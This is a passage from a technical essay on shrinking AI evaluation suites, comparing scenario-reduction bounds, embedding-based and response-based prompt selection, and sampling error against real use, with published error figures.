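|R(M, P) − R(M, Q)| ≤ L · D(K) + v(L).

The inequality holds for every L, so the evaluator can use whichever value makes the right-hand side smallest. In the example, D(K) is 0.8:

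| L | Exceptions | v(L) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | prompts at 0, 2 and 10 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | prompt at 2 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | none | 0 | 0.76 |

The best choice gives 0.24, close to the actual error of 0.20.

Learning theorists use a similar condition called probabilistic Lipschitzness. An ordinary Lipschitz condition must hold for every pair of points, but the probabilistic version allows violations with probability at most φ(L), a function that falls as L grows. One variant, from research on transferring a predictor to new data, draws the pairs from a transport plan. If that plan is the redistribution rule, the probability of drawing a violating pair is exactly v(L).

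In learning theory, φ usually describes how the correct labels vary across the data, which does not depend on the predictor. But v(L) describes one model's mistakes, so it can change with every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 got the same 43 theorems right in their original wording, but rewording changed Haiku's answers on nine times as many theorems as it did DeepSeek's. An evaluator who measured v(L) on DeepSeek V3 would have badly underestimated it for Haiku.

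Calculating the exception weight v(L) exactly requires the new model's loss on every dropped prompt, which means running the full suite. The evaluator can estimate v(L) from a random sample of dropped prompts, but could use the same sample to estimate the reduction error directly, without L or an embedding. The exception weight is therefore more useful for explaining why a reduced suite works or fails than for saving runs.

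### Whether a dropped prompt resembles its nearest kept prompt

Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues tested something close to the Lipschitz assumption in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026), using existing scores for 66 models. They chose subsets in which no two prompts were closer than a set threshold, then paired each dropped prompt with the nearest kept one. For comparison, they also paired prompts with the same category and difficulty, regardless of distance.

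| Benchmark | Same result on nearest pairs | Same result on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Among prompt pairs matched on category and difficulty, closeness in the embedding raised agreement between results by at most half a percentage point. By chance alone, a model that passes half of all prompts would get the same result on both prompts in 50% of unrelated pairs, and one that passes 70% would do so in 58%.

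The embeddings carried some information about difficulty. The share of models that solved a dropped prompt correlated at 0.10 to 0.21 with the share that solved its nearest kept prompt, compared with 0.00 for random pairs. For random pairs in the same category, the correlation was 0.09 to 0.11, so the subject of a question accounts for much of the effect.

These figures give a rough idea of v(L). If L is small, any pair with one pass and one fail is an exception. The recommended subsets for these three benchmarks drop 67% to 74% of the prompts. If 36% to 42% of the dropped prompts have a different result from their nearest kept prompt, the exception weight is about 0.25 to 0.31 for the average model. The bound is then at least that large before adding L · D(K). Measured errors in accuracy for the recommended subsets were only 0.036 to 0.048, although the study used plain averages instead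 of redistributed weights.

### Choosing prompts from their text

Several groups have nevertheless chosen good subsets by using embeddings of the text. The most extensive comparison is that of Yao and colleagues, who measured relative error in the overall score and within capability categories:

| Method | Overall, 80 prompts | Within categories, 80 prompts | Overall, 200 prompts | Within categories, 200 prompts |
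|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 0.050 | 0.141 | 0.053 | 0.113 |
| k-means | 0.080 | 0.254 | 0.061 | 0.141 |
| Random | 0.084 | 0.213 | 0.079 | 0.174 |
| k-center | 0.139 | 0.290 | 0.106 | 0.150 |

The k-means and k-center results in the table use the same text embeddings as facility location. With 80 prompts, k-means barely beat random selection overall and did worse within categories. The k-center method repeatedly adds the prompt farthest from those already kept, which favours unusual prompts. A plain average then gives these the same influence as typical ones, which may explain k-center's large errors.

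Facility location had an advantage over random selection that may have little to do with similar losses. Yao and colleagues set the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, so the method had to cover each benchmark separately. They do not state whether the random selection was also spread across benchmarks. If it was not, a draw of 80 prompts would include about 18 of the 35 benchmarks on average, because MMLU and MMLU-Pro together have 42% of the prompts. The scoring rule leaves out any benchmark with no kept prompts, so the random estimate would average over about half of the benchmarks.

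The paper also tested facility location without separating prompts by benchmark, and this version still beat random selection at every size from 70 to 200 prompts. It also tends to cover many benchmarks, since prompts from the same benchmark usually resemble each other. Comparing it with a random draw of a fixed number of prompts from each benchmark would show how much of the gain comes from choosing representative prompts and how much from including more benchmarks.

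This experiment differs from scenario reduction in two other ways. Its scores are plain averages, calculated without redistributing weights. The selection also used more than the prompts, since the embeddings included answer keys and the researchers used scores from 12 of the models to set how many similarities to keep per prompt, then tested on the other six models.

Kjorvezir and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with random selection. They worked within one benchmark at a time and drew 1,000 random subsets of exactly the same size as their own. The table shows the rank correlation with the full benchmark across the 66 models, and the mean error in accuracy points:

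| Benchmark | Prompts kept | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random | Error, chosen | Error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 116 of 446 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| IFEval | 200 of 541 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 of 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 332 of 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

On average, random subsets ranked the models at least as well as the method's subsets did, and their errors were between a third and two-thirds as large. The median of the method's 2,558 variants preserved the ranking better than only about 16% of random subsets of the same size.

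The larger errors may have arisen because keeping prompts far apart removes many from crowded regions of the embedding. As a result, mathematics questions fell from 12.5% of MMLU-Pro to 6.4% of the subset, while biology questions rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. A plain average over the subset therefore estimates the score on a different mix of subjects. The redistribution rule would correct much of this by giving a kept prompt from a crowded region the weight of its dropped neighbours, but the study did not test this.

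It did test k-medoids, the closest of its methods to scenario reduction because it aims to minimise D(K). At the same subset sizes, k-medoids had an average rank correlation of 0.987, compared with 0.986 for random selection and 0.983 for the independent sets. Text embeddings therefore gave almost no advantage within a single benchmark. This makes it more likely that much of facility location's advantage in the larger study came from covering more benchmarks.

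### Accurate averages and new models

A reduced suite can be accurate even if the Lipschitz assumption is badly wrong, because errors can cancel, as they do in random subsets. An embedding-based subset's accuracy is evidence for the assumption only if the subset is more accurate than random subsets with the same size and benchmark coverage. Even then, it shows only that nearby prompts have similar losses on average for the tested models, and there could be any number of exceptions with losses that differ by any amount.

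With an exception weight of 0.3, an error of 0.03 requires most of the differences to cancel. An untested model may have a different number of exceptions and a different amount of cancellation. If it had the same exception weight but passed the kept prompt and failed the dropped one in every exceptional pair, the exceptions alone would produce an error of 0.3.

Differences with the same sign occur in practice. On GSM8K, all 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested were 3.3 to 6.4 points less accurate averaged over all wordings than on the original wording. The models may have seen the original questions in training, or some rewordings may be slightly harder or faulty. If a suite contained both originals and rewordings and the evaluator kept mostly originals, the reduced suite would underestimate the risk of all 13 models, and adding more questions of the same kind would not remove the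 error.

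## Measuring similarity by how earlier models answered

Evaluators often know which earlier models passed each prompt, for example because they have already run 30 models on the full suite. Two prompts that the same models passed may be similar in the way that matters for the Wasserstein bound, even if one is about chemistry and the other about tax law. An evaluator can build the ground cost from these results and then reduce the suite as before.

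### Scenarios that cost the same

Some stochastic programmers compare scenarios by their effect on costs, an approach known as problem-based scenario reduction. The straight-line distance between two demand curves does not reflect how an electricity operator can respond to them. Two weeks with evening peaks on different days can be far apart as lists of 168 hourly values and still cost the same under every sensible schedule. Conversely, costs can differ sharply between two nearly identical weeks if one of them needs an extra generating unit.

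Bertsimas and Mundru (2022) compare two scenarios by regret in *Optimization-based Scenario Reduction for Data-Driven Two-stage Stochastic Optimization*. Regret is how much worse the objective value gets in one scenario when using the best decision for the other instead of its own. They average the regret in both directions and add a multiple of the ordinary distance. On synthetic and real data, their method did significantly better than random sampling and a standard Wasserstein reduction when it kept 1% to 2% of the scenarios. Their theory relied on stability results that require a true distance, and Peyrouset and Tran's bound fills this gap.

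Regret helps a planner choose between decisions, but it leaves out costs that no decision can change. If a shop pays a tax that rises with demand, the tax changes its average cost but not its regret. An evaluator wants to know the risk itself, so her ground cost has to include the whole difference in loss.

*Problem-Driven Scenario Clustering in Stochastic Optimization* (Keutchayan, Ortmann and Rei, 2021) compares scenarios directly by their costs. Two scenarios can merge without error if they cost the same under every decision, however different they look. Three scenarios can merge if one of them always costs the average of the other two. The paper defines a cluster's discrepancy as the largest gap, over the relevant decisions, between the cluster's average cost and its representative's cost. The cost of the decision that is best on the reduced set then exceeds the true optimum by at most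 twice the weighted sum of these discrepancies. Unlike the Wasserstein bound, this bound allows errors within a cluster to cancel. In one test, on where to build facilities, the method found a near-optimal solution with a single scenario.

*Problem-based optimal scenario generation and reduction in stochastic programming* (Henrion and Römisch, 2018) uses no ground cost. Römisch helped invent the original method, but he and Henrion describe its distances as coarse estimates that essentially ignore the specific stochastic program. They choose scenarios and weights to minimise the largest difference in expected cost that appears in the stability theorem, instead of an upper bound on that difference. The redistribution rule no longer gives the best weights, so the planner has to solve another optimisation problem for every subset she considers. Henrion and Römisch leave numerical tests to later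 work.

These methods require a planner to compute the costs of many decisions in many scenarios. In AI evaluation, a model takes the place of a decision and a prompt takes the place of a scenario. Evaluators often have the equivalent data already because they have run earlier models on every prompt.

### Anchor Points

Call the models that have already run on the full suite the source models, M₁ to M_S, and the new one the target model, T. The response vector of a prompt is the list of the source models' losses on it. One possible ground cost between two prompts is the sum of the differences between their response vectors:

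c(x, y) = |ℓ(M₁, x) − ℓ(M₁, y)| + … + |ℓ(M_S, x) − ℓ(M_S, y)|

If every loss is 0 or 1, this is the number of source models that passed one prompt and failed the other.

Anchor Points (Vivek et al., 2024) applies the same idea. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes the method as grouping prompts by their response vectors with k-means and keeping the most central prompt of each cluster. The target's estimated score is the average of its scores on the kept prompts, weighted by cluster size. If all prompts in the suite have equal weight, this matches the redistribution rule with a different ground cost. The match is exact if every dropped prompt is closer to its own cluster's kept prompt than to any other kept prompt, which k-means does not ensure.

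Prompts with identical response vectors have a ground cost of zero between them, so merging them causes no error for any source model. Whether it causes an error for the target model depends on how much that model resembles the source models.

### Item response theory

tinyBenchmarks, another method from 2024, replaces the response vector with a few fitted numbers. They come from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In the simplest version, a model has an ability θ, and a prompt has a difficulty β and a number α for how strongly ability affects the result:

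probability of passing = 1/(1 + e^(−(αθ − β)))

The evaluator fits α and β for every prompt from the source models' results, clusters the prompts by these two numbers and keeps one prompt per cluster. The ground cost is therefore the distance between two prompts' values of α and β. After running the target on the kept prompts, the evaluator estimates the target's θ and uses the formula to predict the target's results on the dropped prompts. The version that performed best blends this prediction with the cluster-weighted average.

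If the formula is right, it bounds the Lipschitz constant L. The probability changes by at most 1/4 per unit of αθ − β, and αθ − β changes by at most √(1 + θ²) per unit of distance between prompts. L is therefore at most √(1 + θ²)/4, which is 0.35 for a model with an ability of 1 and 0.79 for one with an ability of 3. This is a much stronger basis for a bound than text embeddings, but it assumes that a single number describes each model, which is not true of a target that is better than the source models at mathematics and worse at law.

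Bowyer and colleagues tried versions with 5 and 10 ability scores per model, but a single score usually predicted best on pass/fail benchmarks. They also note that the formula is slow to fit and that its predictions vary enough to make model rankings less reliable.

### A bound for combinations of source models

A guarantee for response vectors requires an assumption about the target. Suppose that its loss on every prompt is nearly a fixed combination of the source models' losses:

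ℓ(T, x) = a₁ ℓ(M₁, x) + … + a_S ℓ(M_S, x) + r(x), with |r(x)| ≤ e for every x

Let a be the largest of the multipliers a₁ to a_S, ignoring their signs. The transport argument then gives a bound in three steps:

1. For a dropped prompt x and its nearest kept prompt y, the target's losses differ by at most |a₁| times the difference in M₁'s losses, plus |a₂| times the difference in M₂'s, and so on, plus |r(x)| + |r(y)|.
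2. The terms for the source models add up to at most a · c(x, y), and the other two to at most 2e.
3. Under the redistribution rule, the weighted sum of these limits is at most a · D(K) + 2e, with D(K) calculated from the new ground cost.

So

|R(T, P) − R(T, Q)| ≤ a · D(K) + 2e.

Adding a constant to the combination changes nothing, since it has the same average on both suites.

For example, take five prompts with weights of 0.2, two source models, and a target whose loss is always the average of theirs:

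| | M₁ | M₂ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| x₃ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| x₄ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| x₅ | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 |

The evaluator keeps x₂ and x₄ and moves the other prompts' weight to them, so their new weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The weight moved times the distance totals 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.14. Both multipliers are 0.5 and e is 0, so the bound is 0.07. The target's true risk is 0.36 and the estimate is 0.31, so the actual error is 0.05.

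Suppose a different target has the same losses except that it always fails x₁, which both source models always pass. Its true risk is 0.56, but the estimate is still 0.31. With the same multipliers, e is 1 and the bound is above 2. Replacing 2e with the weighted sum of |r(x)| + |r(y)| over the dropped prompts lowers the bound to 0.07 + 0.20 = 0.27, but the evaluator can't calculate this bound without knowing that the target fails x₁.

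A new kind of model can break the assumption. For example, its developer might have trained it to refuse questions about chemicals, so that it fails prompts that every earlier model passed, or it might use tools that the source models lacked. A target that is better than all the source models may need large multipliers. If its loss is 1.5 times the best source model's minus 0.5 times a weaker one's, a is 1.5 and the bound is three times as loose as for an even average of two models.

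The kept prompts provide little information about e. If there are at least as many source models as kept prompts, some combination of the source models usually matches the target's results on the kept prompts exactly, however the target performs on the others.

### Matching the source models exactly

The evaluator can get a tighter bound without the transport plan. Averages are linear, so the target's reduction error is the same combination of the source models' reduction errors, plus at most 2e. The evaluator already knows the source models' errors. In the example they are 0.04 and 0.06, and their average, 0.05, is exactly the target's error.

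She can also choose weights that make the source errors zero. Keeping x₁, x₂ and x₄ with weights of 0.04, 0.48 and 0.48 gives risks of 0.24 for M₁ and 0.48 for M₂, both correct. The estimate for the original target, 0.36, is then also exact. This is Henrion and Römisch's approach with a finite list of models in place of the decisions. She can find the weights for a given subset by solving an ordinary linear program.

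With S source models, S + 1 suitably weighted prompts are always enough to reproduce the models' risks on the full suite exactly. The full suite's average response vector is a weighted average of points in S dimensions, and by Carathéodory's theorem, at most S + 1 of those points are needed to produce the same average. For 30 source models, 31 prompts are enough, however large the full suite is.

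A subset's accuracy on the models used to build it is therefore very weak evidence that it will work for other models. The three-prompt subset makes no error on either source model, but for the target that fails x₁ it gives an estimate of 0.40 instead of 0.56, an error that comes entirely from r.

### Regression on the kept prompts

Bowyer and colleagues choose the weights by regression. Their formula predicts a model's full score as a constant plus a weighted sum of its scores on the kept prompts. The weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, and a penalty on large weights (ridge regression) keeps the formula from fitting the source models too closely. A second version, kernel ridge regression, also uses the products of pairs of scores.

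The combination bound also holds for ridge regression, with two changes. The multipliers a₁ to a_S must add up to 1 because of the constant term, and 2e becomes e multiplied by (1 + the sum of the absolute values of the regression weights). Large positive and negative weights that cancel on the source models can therefore magnify any unusual behaviour in the target.

The paper chooses prompts with mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance), a standard procedure that adds one prompt at a time. It favours prompts whose results carry a lot of information about the overall score and little about the results on prompts already chosen. mRMR tends to select prompts of medium difficulty, while Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks select a range that resembles the whole benchmark.

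The main tests used seven pass/fail benchmarks and 448 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results for open models. Each method kept 10% of a benchmark and learned from 30 source models. In the first column of the table, the source models cover the whole range of scores. In the other two, the target models are the best 30% and the source models come from the bottom 70% or the bottom 50%. The figures are root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

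| Method | Similar models | Stronger targets, sources from bottom 70% | Stronger targets, sources from bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR with kernel regression | 1.93 | 8.58 | 11.36 |
| mRMR with ridge regression | 2.22 | 9.14 | 12.17 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with ridge regression | 2.48 | 8.35 | 11.32 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.35 | 4.10 | 4.28 |
| Anchor Points | 4.88 | 10.11 | 11.69 |
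| Random prompts, plain average | 3.54 | 3.84 | 3.82 |
| Random prompts, corrected average (AIPW) | 3.02 | 3.52 | 3.57 |

On similar models, regression was clearly the best approach. Anchor Points also improved when regression replaced its cluster weights on the same kept prompts. With cluster weights, Anchor Points was less accurate than a plain average over random prompts, even though only Anchor Points used results from earlier models, 30 in all.

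The most central prompt of a cluster may be a poor substitute for the cluster's average when results are pass or fail. If a model passes 80% of the prompts in a cluster, it will probably pass the central one too, and the estimate will count the whole cluster as passed. The opposite error occurs in clusters the model mostly fails, but the two errors may not cancel out.

Regression mattered less for rankings, since a plain average of the scores on the prompts that mRMR chose ranked the models about as well as kernel regression did. Evaluators who only need to rank similar models may therefore get most of the benefit from the choice of prompts.

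### Stronger models than before

The order of the methods reversed when the targets were stronger than the source models. Kernel regression's error rose from 1.93 to 11.36 points, while random selection's error barely changed. Random selection beat every alternative except AIPW, which also uses randomly drawn prompts but corrects their average with predictions from the source models. AIPW's advantage was small, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

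Rankings also became less accurate. With similar models, mRMR and kernel regression put about 8% of model pairs in the wrong order. This rose to about 24% with source models from the bottom half, compared with 12% for random prompts.

Kernel regression's errors on stronger models seem to have mostly the same sign. Its average absolute error was 10.5 points, nearly as large as the root-mean-square error of 11.4, which happens when most errors are about the same size. A method fitted only to weak models would produce this pattern if it predicted scores too close to theirs. Bowyer and colleagues observed a milder version of it even on similar models, with predictions too low for the best models and too high for the worst. tinyBenchmarks was more accurate on stronger models, perhaps because its ability scale can extend beyond the source models.

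Zhang, Dorner and Hardt had studied the same problem in 2025. According to Bowyer and colleagues, Zhang's group proposed AIPW specifically to predict more powerful models' scores from weaker models' scores. The 2025 work also supplied the processed leaderboard data and the idea of testing elaborate methods against random subsets with regression.

Testing on a new developer's models increased error much less than testing on much more capable models. Another test left one whole family at a time, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, out of the source models. On six benchmarks, mRMR with kernel regression had an error of 1.92 points for the excluded families, compared with 1.90 for similar models. The error of Anchor Points rose from 4.54 to 5.43. All the families came from the same leaderboard, so the excluded models shared abilities and training methods with the rest.

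Regression is therefore useful for comparing training checkpoints or small changes to a model of ordinary ability. It is a poor choice for a company's most capable model yet, whose evaluation often matters most.

### EssenceBench and RepCore

Later papers report large savings, but mainly for target models that resemble the source models. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes EssenceBench, which searches for subsets of prompts that predict known scores well. It first removes prompts whose text or pass/fail pattern is too similar to that of an earlier prompt. A genetic algorithm then starts from random subsets, combines the most accurate ones, makes small random changes and repeats. EssenceBench measures a subset's accuracy by fitting a curve from subset scores to full scores on one group of models and checking the predictions on another.

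The table compares its errors with those of random subsets, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Random, 50 prompts | EssenceBench, 50 prompts | Random, 500 prompts | EssenceBench, 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.69 | 2.77 | 1.04 | 0.38 |
| ARC | 3.15 | 2.40 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| HellaSwag | 2.57 | 2.26 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| WinoGrande | 3.50 | 2.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| MMLU | 3.50 | 2.41 | 1.17 | 0.60 |

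The paper's best-known result is that 50 of HellaSwag's 10,000 prompts keep 95% of models within 5% of their original rank. But at that size, random subsets had an error only 14% larger than EssenceBench's. Its advantage is much greater with 500 prompts, where it cuts the error by 39% to 64%. All the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, so these results don't show how EssenceBench would perform on a model stronger than any listed there.

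RepCore is for new benchmarks that few models have been tested on. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, point out that with few source models, many prompts have the same response vector. For example, ten models can produce at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pass/fail patterns, while BIG-Bench Hard has 6,511 prompts.

RepCore therefore also uses the source models' internal activations at the end of each response. A small neural network, trained to predict from these activations whether the response was correct, compresses them to 32 numbers. RepCore averages these numbers over the source models to give each prompt a position, then clusters the prompts and keeps one from each cluster. To estimate a target model's score, it fits a line relating the target's results on the kept prompts to the share of source models that passed them, and uses the line to predict the target's results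 on the dropped prompts. The evaluator needs internal access to the source models but not to the target.

With ten source models and 50 kept prompts, the results were as follows. Errors are mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Measure | Random | Anchor Points | tinyBenchmarks | RepCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | Rank correlation | 0.905 | 0.867 | 0.901 | 0.913 |
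| | Error | 5.4 | 7.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| GSM8K | Rank correlation | 0.917 | 0.840 | 0.896 | 0.938 |
| | Error | 3.7 | 14.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | Rank correlation | 0.861 | 0.782 | 0.863 | 0.874 |
| | Error | 5.3 | 10.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

RepCore had the best rank correlation on all three benchmarks, though random selection was close behind. Anchor Points did not improve on GSM8K as the subset grew. Its error was 13.3 points with 10 prompts and 14.4 with 50, probably because of a systematic error that more clusters could not remove.

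Zhang and colleagues drew the ten source models at random from a pool of 90 to 101 models and used the rest as targets, so the source models were typical of the targets, as in the first column of the earlier table. Most of the other methods failed when the source models were chosen to be weaker than the targets, and Zhang and colleagues did not run that test.

### Suites that nearly every model passes

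Response vectors are least informative when the source models rarely fail, which is common in safety testing. Suppose that each of 30 source models fails 1% of the prompts in a safety suite. If the failures are independent, about 74% of the prompts (0.99³⁰) have a response vector of all zeros. The share is higher if the models tend to fail the same prompts.

The ground cost between any two of these 7,400 prompts is zero, so one kept prompt can represent them all with a weight of 0.74. If a new model fails a tenth of them, those failures add 0.074 to its risk, but the estimate adds either nothing or 0.74, depending on whether the model passes the kept prompt. The calculated transport cost for the group is zero in both cases, which would normally indicate a perfect reduction.

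The other methods have related problems. A prompt that every source model passed carries no information about differences in their overall scores, so mRMR's selection criterion doesn't favor it and regression gives it no weight. In item response theory, the results show only that such a prompt is easy for all the source models, and its fitted difficulty depends mostly on the evaluator's initial assumptions. RepCore's activations might still distinguish these prompts, but its network learns from both correct and incorrect responses, and few would be incorrect. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets for models much better or worse than the source models, because such a model may pass or fail every kept prompt.

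Finer scores would help in some cases. If the evaluator runs each source model 200 times on a prompt, she can distinguish a failure rate of 2% from one near zero. This takes a lot of compute, but she only has to do it once for each source model. She could also include source models with weaker safety training. They fail more often, which would help distinguish the prompts from one another, though a new model might fail for different reasons.

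Another option is to add a multiple of the text distance to the ground cost, much as Bertsimas and Mundru add ordinary distance to regret. Prompts that every source model passed would no longer be at distance zero from each other, so the reduction would spread the kept prompts over different subjects. But closeness in text is a poor predictor of whether a model will pass both prompts. A random sample from the 7,400 prompts doesn't assume that prompts with similar text get similar results. If the new model fails a tenth of the prompts, 100 random draws would include about ten failures, and the chance of finding none is less than 1 in 30,000.

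## When the suite is a sample and the model shapes the scenarios

The Wasserstein bound compares a reduced suite with the full one, but developers want to know how a model will perform in real use. Write U for the distribution of prompts that users actually send, and S for the average loss that an evaluator records on the reduced suite. Then

S − R(M, U) = [S − R(M, Q)] + [R(M, Q) − R(M, P)] + [R(M, P) − R(M, U)].

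The brackets contain the measurement error, the reduction error and the sampling error, in that order. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most the sum of their sizes. If the three are at most 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, the score is within 0.10 of the model's risk in real use. A perfect reduction would lower this limit only to 0.07, because the choice of prompts affects only the reduction error. If the limits on the measurement and sampling errors are 95% confidence limits, the limit on the total error holds with at least 90% probability.

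Planners have the same problem. According to *Scenario Reduction Revisited*, the large scenario set they start from is usually a random sample from the true distribution or a record of past observations.

### What 10,000 random prompts guarantee

Suppose an evaluator draws the full suite at random from real use. If the developer finished the model before the draw, then by Hoeffding's inequality the model's risk on 10,000 prompts is within 0.014 of its risk in real use, with 95% probability.

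A guarantee for every model with a given Lipschitz constant L requires a small Wasserstein distance between U and the suite, and this distance shrinks much more slowly than the margin of ±0.014 as the suite grows. Fournier and Guillin (2013) prove in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* that in d dimensions, with d at least 3, the average distance for a sample of n prompts is at most a constant times n^(−1/d), provided that extreme values are rare enough, as they are for embeddings of length 1. Halving the margin takes 40,000 prompts, while halving the Wasserstein distance in 20 dimensions takes about 10 billion at this rate.

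For prompts spread evenly over a cube, no better rate is possible, because even the best set of points improves at the same rate.

The distance can fall faster if real use is simpler, but only up to a limit. Suppose users send only two prompts, each half the time. The sample will contain slightly too many of one, by an amount that typically shrinks like 1/√n, and that surplus weight has to move all the way to the other prompt. Fournier and Guillin point out that the same happens whenever a distribution has two separate parts, however smooth each part is.

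Both guarantees also assume independent draws. If the 10,000 prompts come from 500 randomly chosen users who sent 20 each, the evaluator has made only 500 independent draws. Averaging each user's losses and applying Hoeffding's inequality to the 500 averages gives ±0.061. Fournier and Guillin extend their bounds on the Wasserstein distance to some kinds of dependent data, including Markov chains.

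### Suites that do not come from real use

Experts write the questions in many benchmarks, and language models generate them in others. In both cases, nobody sampled the questions from real use, so the margin of ±0.014 has no basis. At best, it applies to further questions from the same experts.

Suppose that 30% of real prompts are vague, but the experts wrote only clear ones. A model with a loss of 0.1 on clear prompts and 0.4 on vague ones has a risk of 0.10 on the suite and 0.19 in real use. This error of 0.09 would remain even if the experts wrote ten times as many clear prompts. The evaluator could correct it by raising the weight of vague prompts to 30% if the suite had a few, but it has none.

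The Wasserstein bound does account for the missing prompts. If every vague prompt is at least 0.5 from the nearest suite prompt, the distance between U and P is at least 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. But the evaluator can't find this out from the suite alone, because she also needs to know what users send.

Generated prompts can make a sample look larger than it is. If a language model writes 100 variations on each of 100 real prompts, the suite has 10,000 prompts but only 100 draws from real use, so the margin is ±0.136, the same as for the 100 real prompts alone.

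Training on the suite causes a different problem, even if the prompts were a perfect random sample. Suppose a model has memorised the answers, so its loss is 0 on every suite prompt and 0.3 on everything else. The random-sample guarantee no longer applies, but the Wasserstein bound still does. If every real prompt is 0.6 from the nearest suite prompt, L is only 0.5 and the Wasserstein distance is at least 0.6, so the bound allows an error of at least 0.3, which is the actual error. When prompts are far apart, L can be small even if the model has memorised the whole suite.

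### Wasserstein balls

An evaluator who cannot treat the suite as a random sample can instead choose a radius ρ to state how different she thinks real use might be. The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the suite contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance of ρ from it. With a radius of 0.1, for example, a tenth of real prompts could lie 1 away from anything in the suite, or every real prompt could differ from a suite prompt by 0.1.

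For any distribution in the ball, the model's risk is at most Lρ away from its risk on the full suite. If the ground cost obeys the triangle inequality, the reduced suite's distance D(K) simply adds to the radius:

|R(M, U) − R(M, Q)| ≤ L · (ρ + D(K)).

With L = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and D(K) = 0.2, the limit is 0.15.

Planners use these balls in distributionally robust optimisation, where they look for the decision with the lowest worst-case expected cost over the ball. These problems are harder to solve than ordinary stochastic programs, so, according to *Scenario Reduction Revisited*, reducing the set at the ball's centre should save a lot of computation.

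The difficult part is justifying the radius. One way is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), the radius is then of order n^(−1/d) above two dimensions, the same slow rate as before. In practice, according to *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), this theoretical radius makes decisions too conservative. The paper recommends calibrating the radius by bootstrapping (resampling the data) or by cross-validation, which tests each candidate radius on data held back from the calculation.

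Smaller radii can be valid because, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains, a ball that contains the true distribution is sufficient but not necessary for the worst-case risk to be a valid upper limit. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) gives a rule for choosing the radius that avoids the curse of dimensionality. For example, if a single model is fixed in advance, L is 0.5 and the suite has 10,000 random prompts, a radius of 0.027 gives a margin of 0.5 × 0.027, or about 0.014, the same as Hoeffding's inequality. The true distribution probably lies far outside such a small ball, but this model's average loss is still within the margin.

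None of these methods helps if the suite came from a different source than real use. Bootstrapping and cross-validation compare parts of the suite with each other, so they cannot detect that a kind of prompt is missing from the whole suite. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* makes a similar criticism, that the statistical results do not directly describe performance under a particular shift of interest.

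An evaluator with access to usage logs could measure the distance between the suite and a sample of real prompts. That distance needs a baseline, because even two samples from the same distribution can be far apart, much as Li and Xiong's random MMLU subsets were far from the full benchmark. The evaluator could split the real prompts in half, measure the distance between the halves, and compare it with the distance from one half to a sample of the suite of the same size. If the second distance were clearly larger, that would show that the suite differs from real use, but it would not give an upper limit on how much.

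Without logs, she can calculate how far real use can be from the suite before the risk might exceed the acceptable limit. If the suite risk is 0.20, L is 0.5 and the highest acceptable risk is 0.25, the model is acceptable for any real use within a radius of 0.1 around the suite. A reader who thinks that more than a tenth of real prompts are unlike anything in the suite knows not to rely on the result.

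### Scenarios that depend on the model

In a single-turn test, every model receives the same prompts, and only the losses differ. In a conversation, the user's second message depends on the model's first reply. An agent that deletes a file will later receive an error message that a more careful agent won't. Each model therefore has its own distribution of inputs, and a set of recorded conversations represents only the model that took part in them.

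*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of models that change their own data. Its example is a bank that charges high interest to applicants its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default. In the theory, a distribution map assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) that results from using it. The model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ).

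A small calculation, adapted from a coin-flip example in the paper, shows the effect. Half of a bank's applicants belong to group A and half to group B. Under the old model, which treats everyone alike, 70% of group A and 30% of group B default. A new model predicts 80% and 20%. On the old data, its mean squared error is 0.22. Once the bank uses the new model, its interest rates push the default rates to 76% and 24%, and the error falls to 0.184. The old data therefore made the new model look worse than it is in use, though with other numbers old data can make a model look better than it is.

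Perdomo and colleagues use "decoupled performative risk" for one model's average loss on the data distribution that results from deploying another. An evaluator measures something like it when she takes users' conversations with an old model, cuts them off before the last reply, and has the new model write that reply. The test measures how the new model handles situations that arose with the old one.

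To limit the difference between two models' distributions, the paper assumes that the map is ε-sensitive:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖,

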